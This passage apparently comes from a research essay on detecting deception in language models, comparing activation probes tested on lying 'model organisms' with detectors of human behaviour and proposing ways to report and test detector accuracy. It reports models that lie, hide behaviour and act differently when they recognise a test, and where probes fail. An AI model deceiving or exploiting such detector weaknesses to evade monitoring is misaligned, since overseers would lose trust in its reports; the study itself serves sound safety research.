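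It is less clear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they reason explicitly about being tested. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and others in which such reasoning had little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness they measure.

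People also behave differently when someone is watching, and some autistic people mask in a laboratory as they do elsewhere. That can bias a study, but participants don't usually have a reason to defeat the detector, whereas a strategically deceptive model might.

#### Researchers can control the examples and look inside

Detectors for AI have an advantage here, because they can be tested on lies and honest replies with identical wording. Al Zami and colleagues found 190 replies in which Llama used exactly the same sentence to say that it didn't know the answer. In 78 of them it did know, so the sentence was a lie. A detector that separates these from the 112 honest replies can't be relying on wording. Detectors built from role-played honesty and deceit did no better on the 190 replies than random directions in Llama's activations, which showed that their success on the full dataset had depended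 on wording.

Researchers can also vary one cause at a time in AI models, which was not possible in the eye-contact study. Cooney and colleagues took two of their model organisms and produced the same hidden behaviour by prompting instead of training. The instruction-pair probe still performed close to chance, so the kind of lie was enough to make it fail. A probe that reads the activations after the model is asked whether it lied did well on the prompted versions, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, but worse on the trained ones, so training appears to have caused that probe's drop in accuracy.

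Access to activations can replace a lot of data. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, 100 transcripts with activations from one layer gave an AUC of 0.92 on familiar lies, while 3,000 transcripts without activations gave 0.90. But when they estimated how differently small classifiers treat two groups, more data helped considerably and access to the classifiers' internals hardly helped.

However, generating more transcripts does not create more independent models. The 13 organisms came from two closely related base models, so thousands of their replies may amount to far fewer independent observations, just as 2,962 samples of eye contact from 13 people did.

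#### Base rates and the cost of a false alarm

A school can estimate how many learners lose track of a lesson by quizzing a sample of them. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how often deployed models deceive, and the share of flags that are right depends on that rate. On one organism, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe caught 94% of false denials and flagged 2% of honest ones. At those rates, 84% of flags would be right if one reply in ten were a lie, but 4% would be right if one in 1,000 were.

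The two kinds of detector also differ morally. A false accusation of cheating wrongs a student, and a detector that falsely flags autistic students more often than others is unfair to them. A false alarm about a model mainly wastes a reviewer's time or interrupts someone's work. Types of deception, such as evasion and exaggeration, have no claim to equal treatment, so the arguments for equal error rates between groups of people do not apply to them. Developers still need results by type to find out what their detector would miss.

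### Why the comparison still helps, and how to test it

How much the missing row matters depends on what a developer wants from the detector. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be useful as one auditing tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. A developer with the weak hope can learn a lot from results on constructed lies, which show which detectors to combine and where each one fails. A developer with the strong hope might want to say with 95% confidence that a model has no hidden goal, and no number of good results on instructed lies would justify that claim.

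Experience with detectors of human behaviour suggests a useful way to publish results. For each type of deception, a developer could report sensitivity and specificity at the threshold actually in use, and the number of separate models and scenarios behind each figure. The table would include a row for uninstructed deception, marked "not tested". Natarajan and colleagues recommend choosing a probe for the type of deception an organisation fears most, and readers could see from that row that the choice may be wrong.

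Researchers could begin to test the comparison with existing data by leaving out each of the 28 families in turn, training on the other 27, and checking whether results on the familiar families predict the result on the missing one. Cooney and colleagues also suggest a contest in which one team builds models that lie and another tries to detect the lies with an acceptable rate of false alarms. Both tests would show how well detectors work on an unfamiliar type, but people would still have created the deception.

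A decisive test would use incidents from real deployments. Investigators with full access would rerun each incident with small changes, for example to see whether the model still made the false statement when the statement could not affect what anyone believed. They would finalise the labels before seeing any detector's score, and include honest replies from the same deployments. The detectors and thresholds would be fixed in advance.

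Thirty confirmed incidents would be enough for a rough answer, provided they were separate incidents and not 30 transcripts of one. If a detector caught 27 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 74% to 97%; if it caught 15, from 33% to 67%. If a detector caught 90% of every constructed type but only half of the real cases, the table of results by type would not have shown the loss.
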